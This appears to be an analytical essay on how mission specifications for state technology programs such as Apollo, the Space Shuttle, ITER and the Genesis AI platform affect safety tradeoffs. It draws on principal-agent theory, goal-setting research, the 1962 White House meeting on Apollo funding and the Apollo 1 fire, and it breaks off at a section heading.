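# How Mission Specification Shapes Safety Tradeoffs in Large State Technology Programs

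## What a mission specification contains

State technology programs are large engineering efforts that a government funds or backs to gain an ability that nobody is selling. The best known is Apollo, the American program that first put people on the Moon in 1969. Others include the Space Shuttle, the plants that made material for nuclear weapons, and experimental fusion reactors. Some governments now also fund or guarantee AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers, chips, power supply, data and shared platforms used to train and run AI systems. Every such program has a mission specification, the formal instruction about what it must achieve, by when and within what limits.

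Specifications differ most visibly in whether the program can ever finish. A terminal objective is a goal that a program can complete, such as a Moon landing. An open-ended capability program builds and maintains an ability, such as routine flight to orbit, and has no endpoint. Both kinds of program have had fatal accidents, and people who studied those accidents have variously blamed rigid deadlines, missing goals and weak oversight. It is still unclear whether the goal itself contributes to accidents or is only correlated with other causes.

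### Six parts

A mission specification can contain an end state, a date, a measure of success, limits that the program must respect, a budget and a rule for ending. President Kennedy covered most of these in a few paragraphs on May 25, 1961, when he asked Congress to fund "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. The speech is in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. He hardly needed to state a measure of success, since anybody could see whether a crew had landed and come home. The word "safely" set a limit, which Kennedy backed by asking for unmanned flights to help the crew survive. He also asked for $531 million in fiscal 1962 and estimated that the program would need another seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years.

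He set no conditions for ending the program, but he did rule out scaling back the goal. If the country was going to lower its sights when things got hard, he said, it would do better not to go at all. That matters for safety because lowering the goal is a common way to deal with trouble in a program. Managers who are not allowed to lower the goal or move the date can only spend more money or do less checking.

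President Nixon's approval of the Space Shuttle in January 1972 was a different sort of instruction because it set no point at which the mission would be complete. The press package, NASA's *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), gives figures for schedule and cost: crewed flight by 1978, $5.5 billion for development over six years, less than $10 million a flight, and payload to orbit at $100 a pound, compared with $600 to $700 at the time. Nixon wanted "routine access to space", and NASA officials said there was "no single answer" to why routine operations were so important. Nixon also predicted that the Shuttle would be safer to ride than older spacecraft, but he set no level of risk for NASA to meet.

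ITER is a fusion reactor that Euratom (the European atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The treaty, published with the *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), sets the general goal of demonstrating that fusion energy is scientifically and technologically feasible, and refers to an earlier design report for the technical objectives. The familiar figure of 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating appears in *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Law Insider's collection of contract wording. At the signing, the parties expected to start operation in 2016 and to spend €5 billion on construction over ten years, according to *ITER parties sign agreement*, a European Union research news item from CORDIS.

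The US Genesis Mission is the newest of the four programs compared here. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to build a shared computing platform on which AI systems work on scientific problems. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

| Part | Apollo (1961) | Space Shuttle (1972) | ITER (2006) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
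|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state | A man on the Moon and back | None; routine access to orbit | Feasibility of fusion energy shown, with sustained fusion power | None; a shared AI platform for science |
| Date | Before the end of the decade | Crewed flight by 1978 | Operation in 2016 | None for completion; a first demonstration within 270 days |
| Measure | The landing and the return | Cost per flight and per pound | Ten times the heating power | Research productivity, to double in a decade |
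| Limits | "Safely" | None set as a requirement | The host state's safety and licensing law | Security and classification rules |
| Budget | $531 million, then $7–9 billion over five years | $5.5 billion over six years | €5 billion over ten years for construction | No sum; depends on Congress |
| Ending rule | None | None | 35 years, with possible extension | None |

Only ITER's founders wrote down how the program ends. *Article 24*, the duration clause as reproduced by the Russian legal database Garant, sets a 35-year term for the agreement, with the last five years for shutting down the facilities. At least eight years before the agreement expires, the project's council must set up a special committee to advise it on whether to extend the term. ITER therefore ends when the agreement expires, and neither reaching nor missing the tenfold gain would end it on its own.

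The limits differ in who interprets them. Kennedy left NASA to work out what "safely" required. ITER's managers must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, and its council needs the agreement of Euratom, the host, for decisions on these matters. Within the organization, however, the treaty makes the Director-General responsible for both safety and schedule. An independent safety authority, meaning a body that can refuse permission and does not answer to those responsible for the schedule, therefore has to come from outside, and ITER has one through the licensing process.

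### What a safety tradeoff gives up

A safety tradeoff is a choice that gives up some protection against harm to gain speed, money or performance, or the reverse. Every program makes such tradeoffs, because testing a rocket until nobody had any doubts would mean never flying it. A program can drop a test, run it on a component instead of the whole vehicle, or use up margin, which is the spare time, money, strength or testing that lets it absorb a surprise. Kennedy's unmanned flights were a trade in the opposite direction, because they took money and months but provided knowledge with nobody aboard.

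The people who bear the harm can also change, which is easy to overlook because budgets don't show it. The first astronauts were military test pilots who knew roughly what risks they were accepting. In 1972, NASA planned to send up scientists, doctors and artists with no special flight training. A reactor's hazards fall partly on neighbors who never agreed to them, which is a good reason to hold it to local law.

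A specification can also raise the total risk even if nobody relaxes a rule. NASA wrote in 1972 that the Shuttle's savings would depend on how often it flew, so the economic case depended on many flights. If each flight carries a chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 100, the risk is about 10 percent over ten flights and about 63 percent over a hundred. A program's exposure is the number of times it runs a given risk, and a cost target can increase it as surely as an order to fly more.

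### Missions in science policy

*Does Technology Policy Matter?* (Ergas, 1987) compared seven industrial countries by the goals of their technology policy. It called policy in the United States, Britain and France mission-oriented because their governments pursued radical innovations for clearly stated national goals, mostly in defense. In 1981, defense took 54 percent of research spending in the United States, 49 percent in Britain and 39 percent in France. Policy in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden was diffusion-oriented. Officials and trade associations in those countries used vocational training, common standards and cooperative research to spread technical ability through industry. Japan did both. Ergas conceded that any taxonomy loses information, and that the United States also ran diffusion programs in agriculture and medical research.

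Ergas judged missions by whether they met their product goals, whether they kept to the original time and cost, and whether they succeeded in commercial markets. His criteria did not include harm. He found that French agencies that had accomplished one mission kept themselves going by designing new ones, often in fields for which they were badly suited, and he called this the "Frankenstein" effect. The American Congress was better at ending failed programs, but it seemed to let military programs run too long and to close some civilian ones too early. Ergas suggested that early closure may have left work on the safety and decommissioning of nuclear power plants to private companies.

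Twenty-five years later, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, considered the popular proposal for a new Apollo or Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs) to deal with climate change. They thought both were the wrong model. Each program aimed at one technological capability and ended once it was achieved. The federal government supplied all the money, and the agency that paid for the technology also used it. Low-carbon technology, by contrast, has to win over many private buyers and displace products with powerful backers, and it needs steady support over decades. The paper does not pursue what this difference means for safety. An agency that uses what it builds will suffer some of the results of its own bad tradeoffs, as NASA did with its own crews, but when others deploy the technology, much of the harm falls on them.

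Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, draws a more hopeful lesson from Apollo. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, John P. Nelson's 2021 review of her book *Mission Economy* in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes her argument. She argues that governments do far more than repair market failures, because they also create markets by funding risky research and buying the first products. A mission gives that power a public purpose, and without one, she contends, capitalism concentrates wealth and lacks direction. Nelson sympathizes but doubts the model will transfer. Apollo's engineers had a bounded physical task and agreed on what success was, for the whole program and for each component, so they could learn reliably from every trial, whereas people disagree about what poverty is. Of the six parts, Nelson's objection concerns the measure. Other programs can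 copy Apollo's money and ambition more easily than its success criterion, the observable test by which someone decides whether a goal has been met.

Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula dispute the other half of Mazzucato's argument, her confidence in government. They argue that officials lack the information to choose a direction, face no market test when they choose badly, and have interests of their own. They also argue that established firms capture the money and that nobody counts what it would have achieved elsewhere. They want governments to set fair general rules and leave the search for promising directions to entrepreneurs.

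The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* briefly replies that the critics' arguments are traditional pro-market ones that hardly fit missions as they run in practice. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, is not a neutral party, since it has worked on missions with governments since 2019. It counted 241 active missions in September 2025, down from 261 a year earlier, and worries about "mission-washing", the use of the label for policies that lack the substance. The OECD also lists the benefits that governments expect from missions, then adds that "no mission should be held accountable for these promises". This is an odd disclaimer for a kind of policy promoted for its clear goals, and it supports a good part of the critics' case.

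Accidents hardly figure on either side of this dispute, which is about whether missions are worth the money.

### How sharp the contrast is

*Goals-and-methods matrix* (Turner and Cochrane, 1993) draws a finer distinction from project management. It separates how well a project's goals are defined from how well its managers know the methods for reaching them, which people tend to conflate. The resulting matrix has four kinds of project, and the four programs can fit one cell each.

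| | Methods well defined | Methods poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Goals well defined | ITER | Apollo |
| Goals poorly defined | Space Shuttle | Genesis Mission |

These placings are judgments based on the founding documents. ITER's parties already had a complete engineering design when they signed. Kennedy did not know which rockets would reach the Moon, and proposed developing liquid and solid boosters side by side until one proved superior. NASA could describe the Shuttle down to the size of its cargo bay but gave many purposes for it. The Genesis order leaves both the scientific targets and the way to reach them to be decided later.

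Each cell in the table is only approximately right. NASA had still not chosen the Shuttle's booster in January 1972. ITER's design was complete on paper, yet World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July 2026 that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor vessel, ten years after the machine was supposed to be running. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors now puts Europe's share of the cost alone at €25.8 billion. That figure may not cover the same items as the €5 billion figure from 2006, but the gap is too large for accounting differences alone to explain.

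The distinction between terminal and open-ended programs is also unclear. Nixon's open-ended Shuttle program had more dates and cost targets than Kennedy's speech, and a milestone can put as much pressure on managers as an end state. Apollo reached its goal in July 1969 but still had two missions to fly when Nixon announced the Shuttle in 1972. The Shuttle program had no rule for when to end, but it ended after a last launch in July 2011, according to Science News' *50 years ago, NASA’s space shuttle program got the green light*. Even formal criteria can change; Foray and colleagues mention that the organizers of the Automotive X Prize, a contest for fuel-efficient cars, revised the test for winning several times. It makes more sense to ask how firmly a program's founders fixed each of the six parts than to classify the program as terminal or open-ended.

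### Few programs, many differences

The question is whether a program's specification changes what it gives up when it must decide whether to go ahead on incomplete safety evidence. The ideal test would compare programs with different specifications but the same hazards, money and people. Almost no such pairs exist. Apollo and the Shuttle, both NASA programs, are about as close as the record comes. But NASA expected the Shuttle to cost a quarter as much to develop as Apollo, built it with different technology, and was no longer racing the Soviet Union to land on the Moon.

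Apollo's flight record is also weak evidence that its clear goal made it safer. Apollo flew eleven crews and lost none in flight, though three astronauts died in a launch pad fire in 1967. The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews. If each Apollo flight had carried the same 2 in 135 risk of losing its crew, there would still have been about an 85 percent chance that all eleven crews came home.

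If programs with clear goals prove safer, the choice of problem could be the reason. Governments tend to write terminal objectives for problems they believe engineers can solve, so these programs may start out with better-understood work. Kennedy settled on the Moon partly because his advisers thought the United States could win that contest.

The remaining approach is to study single programs closely, by tracing what people cited when they accepted particular risks and by comparing a program before and after its date or goal changed. Accident inquiries supply much of this record, but they are biased too. Investigators go where something went wrong, so they write thousands of pages about a deadline that pushed managers into one fatal launch and almost nothing about a deadline that pushed them through fifty safe ones.

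## What a clear goal draws effort toward, and away from

People usually give a program a clear goal to concentrate its effort. In a program short of people and money, this may draw effort away from inspection, testing and background research, which lower the chance of an accident but rarely look like progress. Economists have a simple model of how this happens, and of when the problem should be severe and when it should disappear.

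### A model of divided effort

Economists call the person who wants a job done the principal and the person who does it the agent. Older models gave the agent one task, while *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the agent several, some easier to measure than others. In one of its examples, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores may drop whatever the tests leave out. The manager of a technology program is in a similar position, because finished milestones are easy to count but it is hard to see how carefully someone checked a weld.

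Suppose the manager spends p hours a week on progress and s hours on safety. The principal cannot observe either number. She sees only a measure of progress, x = p + ε, where ε is random error, and she pays αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each unit of measured progress. The two tasks compete because the manager's personal cost of working, C(p + s), depends only on total hours, so an hour of safety work is as tiring as an hour of progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the manager is content to work up to some number of hours for the salary alone, and that only the hours beyond that are a burden.

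Suppose the manager does some safety work in a given week, then moves one hour of it to progress. Total hours and the cost of effort stay the same, but expected pay rises by α. The same is true of each further hour, so the manager gains by moving hours until s is zero. This holds for any α above zero. In marginal terms, the manager adds hours to a task until its marginal reward equals the marginal cost C′. Both tasks have the same marginal cost, so both get effort only if they pay the same rate. Safety pays nothing because the principal can't measure it, so she can get safety work only if she pays nothing extra for progress either.

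With no bonus, the manager doesn't care how the hours are split and will follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general point for a home-repair contractor when the customer can measure his punctuality but not his care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

To illustrate the result, suppose the manager can work up to 40 hours a week at no personal cost. Each further hour hurts more than the last, so that T hours cost the manager (T − 40)²/2 dollars in total. Suppose also that the week's work is worth 20 × √(p × s) dollars to the principal, so it is worth nothing if either progress (p) or safety (s) is zero. The salary only moves money from the principal to the manager, so the net gain is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort.

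| Arrangement | Progress hours | Safety hours | Value of work | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only, hours split evenly on request | 20 | 20 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| $10 an hour for progress | 50 | 0 | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| $1 an hour for progress | 41 | 0 | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $10 an hour for both, both measured | 25 | 25 | $500 | $50 | $450 |
| $10 an hour for progress, payable only after 25 hours of safety work | 25 | 25 | $500 | $50 | $450 |

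The manager on the $10 bonus works the longest week on progress and produces nothing of value. Cutting the bonus by nine-tenths doesn't help.

### Measuring safety, weakening the reward, setting a condition

If the principal can measure safety work perfectly, she can pay for both tasks at the same rate and do better than with a salary alone. But safety work is hard to measure. A rocket with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight will probably get through ten flights safely, and one with twice the risk still has an 82 percent chance of doing so. A clean record over ten flights is therefore weak evidence of how careful anyone has been.

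Noise of this kind lowers the best reward for both tasks. Agents who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends on luck, and they want more of it when the measure has a higher variance. If the manager's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the safety measure is 4 in the example, the best rate for safety falls from $10 an hour to $2. The rate for progress falls with it, even though the principal can measure progress exactly, because the two rates have to stay equal. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder it is to measure one task, the less a principal should reward the others that compete with it.

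In the table, weakening the reward has no effect until it reaches zero, because the tasks are assumed to compete completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the case where they compete only partly. Suppose the manager would happily do 20 hours of each task without a bonus, and each extra hour on one task makes that task harder and the other task harder by half as much. Each $3 of hourly reward for progress then adds four hours of progress work and removes two hours of safety work. At $15 an hour, the manager does 40 hours of progress work and 10 of safety work, for a net gain of $250. At $3, the split is 24 and 18, and the net gain is $410, slightly better than with no bonus. Partial competition is probably closer to real programs, in which some work, such as testing an engine, serves both progress and safety.

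A third remedy is to make safety a condition of any reward. In the last row of the table, the manager does exactly 25 hours of safety work, because fewer would forfeit the whole bonus and more would add nothing to it. The principal no longer needs a fine measure of safety, only a reliable way to tell whether the manager met the condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't work out this case, but under their assumptions, a manager who is indifferent to risk does better by skipping safety work entirely unless the chance of being caught is above about 53 percent. A safety requirement that anyone can satisfy with paperwork is therefore a weak condition, however strictly the program enforces it.

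The principal can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two people share a set of tasks, one should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. The principal can then reward the first person strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. This is an economic argument for an independent safety authority whose staff gain nothing from keeping to the schedule. The ITER treaty makes one Director-General responsible for both safety and schedule, which by the same argument is a reason to keep the rewards for schedule modest. Separation has limits, because even if an independent inspector checks each weld, a welder under schedule pressure still makes it.

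Rules can partly substitute for rewards in directing effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal who can't measure performance well benefits from forbidding some competing activities outright. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement.

Few public managers earn a bonus for each milestone, so in a government program the model's reward has to stand for promotion, next year's budget, or public credit, which may be strong or weak. Engineers also care whether people die. An agent who cares about safety behaves as though rewarded for it, so a mild reward for progress need not crowd safety out, though a strong one might. The model is therefore most useful for predicting which way effort will move, and it offers little guidance about how far. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own evidence comes from business. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely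 to employ their own salespeople, instead of independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits their theory, but selling electronics is quite different from running a launch program.

### Experiments on specific goals

Psychologists, most famously Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, have studied how goals affect performance. Over several decades, they found that people given specific, difficult goals perform better than people told to do their best. The result held across hundreds of experiments, dozens of tasks and four continents. By 2006, Locke and Latham were describing performance as rising linearly with the difficulty of the goal, provided that people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, and have no conflicting goals. The last condition matters here because a manager who must meet a date and also keep a crew alive may well have conflicting goals.

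*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that researchers had oversold goal setting and ignored its side effects. Two of the experiments it cites show people neglecting part of a task. In one, by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph that contained errors of grammar and of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a goal of correcting one kind. In the other, by Gilliland and Landis, people picked stocks under goals for quantity and for quality. When both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality and met the quantity goal. This result closely matches the multitask model, in which effort shifts to the task that is easier to measure. It also suggests that adding a safety goal beside a production goal won't protect safety if the safety goal is harder to observe.

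The main evidence on risk-taking comes from Larrick, Heath and Wu, who found that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with easier or vaguer goals. One explanation is that a goal works as a reference point, so falling short feels like a loss and people will gamble to avoid it. On this account, a manager who is behind schedule would be more willing to take a chance than one who is ahead. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found that people with specific, challenging goals were also more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had narrowly missed the target, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on progress reports.

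Ordóñez and colleagues also give examples, the most relevant of which is the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted the car to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and go on sale in 1970. Managers approved it without some safety checks, including one on a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision, and 53 people died in Pinto fires. Ford met its targets for speed to market and fuel economy but neglected things it had not specified, such as safety. The example illustrates this well, but it has the same selection bias as accident inquiries because the researchers chose it for its bad outcome.

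Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with an article whose title asked whether goal setting had gone wild or its attackers had abandoned good scholarship. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* summarized their main charges as poor scholarship and too much reliance on anecdotes, and noted that they called their opponents "reporters with an axe to grind". Locke and Latham acknowledged that one experiment had linked goals to cheating but asked whether the finding was typical. They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn about the dangers of goals. Their earlier work listed ten pitfalls, with remedies such as control systems and firing dishonest employees.

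Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). They agreed that anecdotes can't prove a cause, but pointed to experiments on neglect, risk and cheating, which can. Their better argument was that most studies of goal setting measure only what the goal is about, in tasks that give nobody a chance to cheat or to neglect anything important, so researchers could run such studies for decades and never find a side effect. Latham and Locke responded again in the same issue with *Science and Ethics* (2009), on what should count as evidence against goal setting.

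The two sides agree more than their language suggests on the point that matters for safety, which is that specific goals narrow attention. They disagree about how often the narrowing does serious harm. Locke and Latham are right that a handful of experiments and some corporate disasters can't settle that question, and Ordóñez and colleagues are right about why the larger literature can't settle it either. Ordóñez and colleagues concede that they can't yet say when managers should use goals and when they should give them up. The experiments also don't closely resemble a state program. Students with a proofreading task face no danger to life, have no professional duty to report a fault, and have no inspector looking over their work. The experiments make it likely that a clear goal leads people to neglect unmeasured work, but the size of this effect in a program with thousands of engineers is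 unknown.

Ordóñez and colleagues advise managers to make goals comprehensive and to state an acceptable level of risk in advance, which for a reactor or a rocket means a numerical safety target. But they also cite Tenbrunsel and colleagues, who found that environmental standards can lead people to focus on meeting the measurable standard at the expense of the environment itself. A safety target can likewise draw attention away from hazards it leaves out.

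### What records of large projects add

Laboratory tasks are short, so projects that took years provide a useful comparison. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. On average, rail projects cost 45 percent more, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. These projects had clear goals, such as opening a bridge to traffic, so a well-defined end state evidently doesn't keep a project within its budget. The sample includes hardly any projects with vaguer goals, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

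Edward Merrow, who founded a firm that evaluates large industrial projects, reported in *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011) on 318 projects in industries such as oil, chemicals and mining, each costing more than a billion dollars. About 65 percent failed his tests of cost, schedule and production. The causes he stresses include owners who rush, who spend too little on engineering before construction, and who start before the partners have settled the terms of their deal. The last two are failures to define the project, so they support the view that clarity helps. Rushing, however, is a danger of one kind of clear goal, the demanding deadline. Merrow's definition of failure excludes injuries, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured only cost. Overruns matter to safety because they use up margin, but neither set of figures shows whether managers then gave up safety to recover the money.

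### The meeting of 21 November 1962

The best record of people arguing about this problem inside a state program is a tape of a 1962 meeting in the White House Cabinet Room. Apollo was short of money that autumn, and Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted about $400 million more for the current year. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the agency's administrator, James Webb, refused to ask Congress for it. Holmes then proposed taking the money from other NASA programs, including space science, and Webb refused that too. Holmes complained to journalists and eventually raised the matter with President Kennedy, who called the meeting.

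Kennedy first wanted to know what the extra money would buy. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records that Holmes's schedules showed a first landing in May 1967 with the extra funds and in October 1967 without them. Webb doubted the money would save much time. He and his associate administrator, Robert Seamans, thought a crash program could lose as much time as it gained, because people would face one crisis after another.

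Then Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said it was one of the top priorities. But Kennedy thought everything NASA did should be "tied into getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians", and that other programs could wait six or nine months. He said he wasn't "that interested in space" and that only the race justified such spending. Webb wanted the goal to be preeminence in space, meaning leadership across science, technology and operations.

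Much of the work Webb was defending directly affected the astronauts' safety. Nobody knew whether the Moon's surface could support a spacecraft. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the meeting that they were "making the wildest guesses" about how to land and might cause a terrible disaster. NASA planned to test the surface with Surveyor, an uncrewed lander, which needed a new upper-stage rocket called Centaur. Centaur would also be the first American rocket stage to burn liquid hydrogen, which has to be stored at more than 400 degrees Fahrenheit below zero. The upper stages of Apollo's Saturn V rocket would burn the same fuel, and Webb wanted NASA to learn how to handle it on a smaller vehicle first. Neither Centaur nor Surveyor formally belonged to Apollo, so a manager judged on Apollo's progress had little reason to protect them.

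Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, said that if Apollo overran by $500 million and NASA had to find the money elsewhere, the rest of the space program would be thrown away. Nine days later, Webb gave figures in *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, which Kennedy had asked for. Webb wrote that the lunar program already took three-quarters of NASA's budget. All the major hardware and flight missions outside it, together with the university program, came to $400 million, the same amount as the shortfall in human spaceflight. Cancelling them to cover the gap would eliminate every planetary and astronomical flight, the weather and communications satellites, and nuclear development. It would also recover only a small part of the money, because NASA had already spent so much of it.

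Webb also listed what Apollo still needed to learn from science. Engineers had to know how much radiation the crew would encounter on the way, to design the shielding, and how strong and rough the landing site was, to keep the lander from toppling or sinking. He thought it unfortunate that earlier research had been too narrow to supply most of these answers. This is a good argument for a broad program, because useful research has to begin before anyone can prove the goal depends on it.

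The landing can be read as the measured task in the multitask model and the supporting science as the unmeasured one. Apollo already had the government's highest priority rating for materials, so an explicit statement from Kennedy would not have changed its formal ranking. Webb still expected such a statement to strengthen the reward for visible progress. Boeing wanted to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn, while NASA planned 3,900. McDonnell, which was building the Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month, while NASA allowed $16 million. Both companies wanted to keep their engineers busy. After Kennedy left, Webb told his colleagues that if the president called the landing the top priority, any contractor Webb turned down would leak the refusal to the press.

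His remedy was to tell David Bell, the budget director, that the allocations for other programs were fixed and that Holmes could not use them to cover overruns. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this rule was a constraint used in place of a weaker reward. NASA's contracts had a similar effect. Kennedy seemed surprised that they were not fixed-price, and Webb explained that NASA and its contractors were still working out what to build. Economists have since argued that reimbursing a contractor's costs can be sensible when quality is hard to measure, because it removes the incentive to save money by doing worse work. But it also left contractors with little incentive to save money at all, and Webb spent much of the meeting complaining about that.

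On the tape, however, Kennedy accepted the supporting research as soon as he saw its connection to the landing. He said that programs essential to the landing were justified and that those serving only general preeminence were secondary. Wiesner made nearly the same distinction. By their standard, NASA could use the landing goal to decide which science to hurry and which to delay. Because a landing that kills its crew is a failure, the goal also gave managers a reason to learn about the lunar surface. Webb's broader goal of preeminence provided no such test, and Kennedy objected that the government had claimed preeminence for five years and nobody believed it.

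Webb also had his own reason for not wanting a firm commitment to the landing. He said openly that nobody yet knew whether people could live in weightlessness, and that NASA might have to admit failure on its first priority. A goal as broad as preeminence protects supporting research, but it also makes it hard to judge whether the agency has succeeded.

Kennedy sided with Webb in practice. He neither asked for the extra money nor ordered a faster schedule, and by the summer of 1963 he was publicly describing preeminence in all important aspects of space as the national aim. Holmes resigned that June. Since nobody cut Centaur or Surveyor to pay for Apollo, the episode can't prove that a stricter priority would have starved them of money. It does show how easily someone working on the main goal could misjudge what it needed. Before the meeting, Wernher von Braun, whose center was in charge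 of the Saturn, had written to Congress that Centaur ought to be canceled, but experience with Centaur later helped the engineers who built the Saturn V's upper stages.

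## Fixed dates: Apollo and Artemis

When Kennedy declined to pay for a faster schedule in 1962, he left Apollo's managers with a fixed goal, a fixed date and less money than Brainerd Holmes thought they needed. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, describes the "iron triangle" of performance, cost and delivery date in project management, in which more performance takes more money and time, and a shorter schedule costs more. A program that can't change its goal or its date can only change how much it spends.

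Jones counts reliability as part of performance, so a program can also give up some performance by delivering what it promised, on the promised date, with less proof that it works. For example, managers can start one job before the results of the previous one are in. To outsiders the program looks the same, since the goal and the date haven't changed. Extra money saves time only on jobs that more people or machines can speed up. Once it stops helping, managers can only cut tests and margin.

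NASA has faced this problem in two Moon programs. It kept both the goal and the date for Apollo. For Artemis, its current program to return people to the Moon, it let the landing date slip from 2024 to 2028, and in 2026 it changed the purpose of the next flight.

### All-up testing

George Mueller came to NASA from industry in 1963 to replace Holmes. According to NASA's history of the White House meeting, he ordered a review and found that Holmes had been right about the schedule. The first crewed Apollo flight had already slipped from the spring of 1965 to the end of that year, and it soon slipped into 1966. Mueller calculated that at the pace of September 1963, the first landing might not happen until 1971. Holmes had wanted to close such gaps with money, but Mueller changed how NASA tested its rockets.

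NASA had planned to test its rockets one part at a time over a series of flights. Mueller's approach, known as all-up testing, was to test all the parts together in a single flight. He cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three, and NASA flew only two. He also canceled all crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I.

A simple model shows how all-up testing saves flights. Suppose a rocket has three stages, and each one has an 80 percent chance of working on any flight until it has worked once, after which it never fails. Engineers who test one stage at a time fly the first stage under dummy upper stages until it works, then add the second, then the third. This takes 3.75 flights on average, of which 0.75 fail. Engineers who use all-up testing fly all three live stages from the start and need 1.75 flights on average, of which 0.75 also fail. If p is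 the chance that a stage works, the averages are 3/p flights for stage-by-stage testing and 3/p − 2 for all-up testing. In this model, all-up testing therefore saves two flights on average, whatever the value of p, and causes no extra failures.

A real rocket stage can work once and fail later, so four flights under dummy upper stages give engineers more evidence about a first stage's rare faults than two flights do. After an all-up test fails, engineers also have more new parts to suspect. The saving from all-up testing is harmless only if nobody is aboard when the failures happen.

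On Apollo 6, the second uncrewed Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. NASA's engineers worked out the causes, and NASA put a crew on the next Saturn V instead of flying a third uncrewed test. The crew came home safely, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the risk was reasonable.

By canceling flights, Mueller also exposed fewer crews to danger. Holmes's schedule of October 1962 had 21 crewed launches on the three Saturn rockets by the middle of 1968, while Apollo flew eleven crews in its entire history.

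### The fire of January 1967

On January 27, 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad when a fire broke out. They died before they could escape or anyone could reach them. Jones quotes the review board that NASA's administrator set up. The board thought that a minor fault in equipment or wiring had most probably started the fire, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it. The cabin held pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and many combustible materials lay close to possible ignition sources. The organizations responsible for the test had failed to recognize that it was hazardous.

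Senators and national news commentators blamed the goal of reaching the Moon before 1970, which they called inflexible and meaningless. Some of the engineering record supports them. *Testing to Ensure Mission Success*, Simpkinson's chapter in a NASA book on why Apollo succeeded, describes the acceptance tests that each part had to pass before NASA would install it. Early in the program, NASA left the details to individual designers, and most parts got only a bench test at room temperature and a brief shake in one direction. In a 1967 tally, 64 of the 65 items in the command module's environmental control system, which managed the cabin's air, had no vibration test.

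The weak vibration tests are limited evidence that Apollo's deadline compromised safety. Nobody has shown that a vibration test would have caught whatever started the fire. Simpkinson doesn't blame the deadline for the weak tests, and he reports that they delayed the program because faults that a good test would have caught early turned up late. If managers were trading safety for speed, they therefore gained little time.

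The argument against blaming the deadline is that people at NASA did not expect a fire. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft." Several earlier fires in pure oxygen had killed people, but NASA had used the same atmosphere in its Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fire in flight. A later deadline would have given engineers more time to examine the hazards they took seriously, which did not include a fire in the spacecraft.

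The record of the Apollo 1 fire lacks the evidence that would show how the fixed date influenced it. The review board's members were all government employees, nearly all from NASA, and the board blocked outside access to the information. Congress noted that nobody had investigated whether a weakness in NASA's management had led to the failure. The date may well have left people too busy to question a familiar practice, but that practice is enough to explain the fire on its own.

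Apollo 13 is a partial test of the deadline's role, because it flew nine months after NASA had met Kennedy's date. One of its oxygen tanks burst on the way to the Moon. Thermostat switches designed for 28 volts had run at 65 volts while technicians pressurized the tank before launch. The switches fused shut, the heater stayed on, and the heat damaged the wiring inside. No review had caught the mismatch. As in the 1967 fire, nobody had thought to look for the danger. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the mismatch may date from the earlier rush to meet the deadline.

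### What Apollo did with the delay

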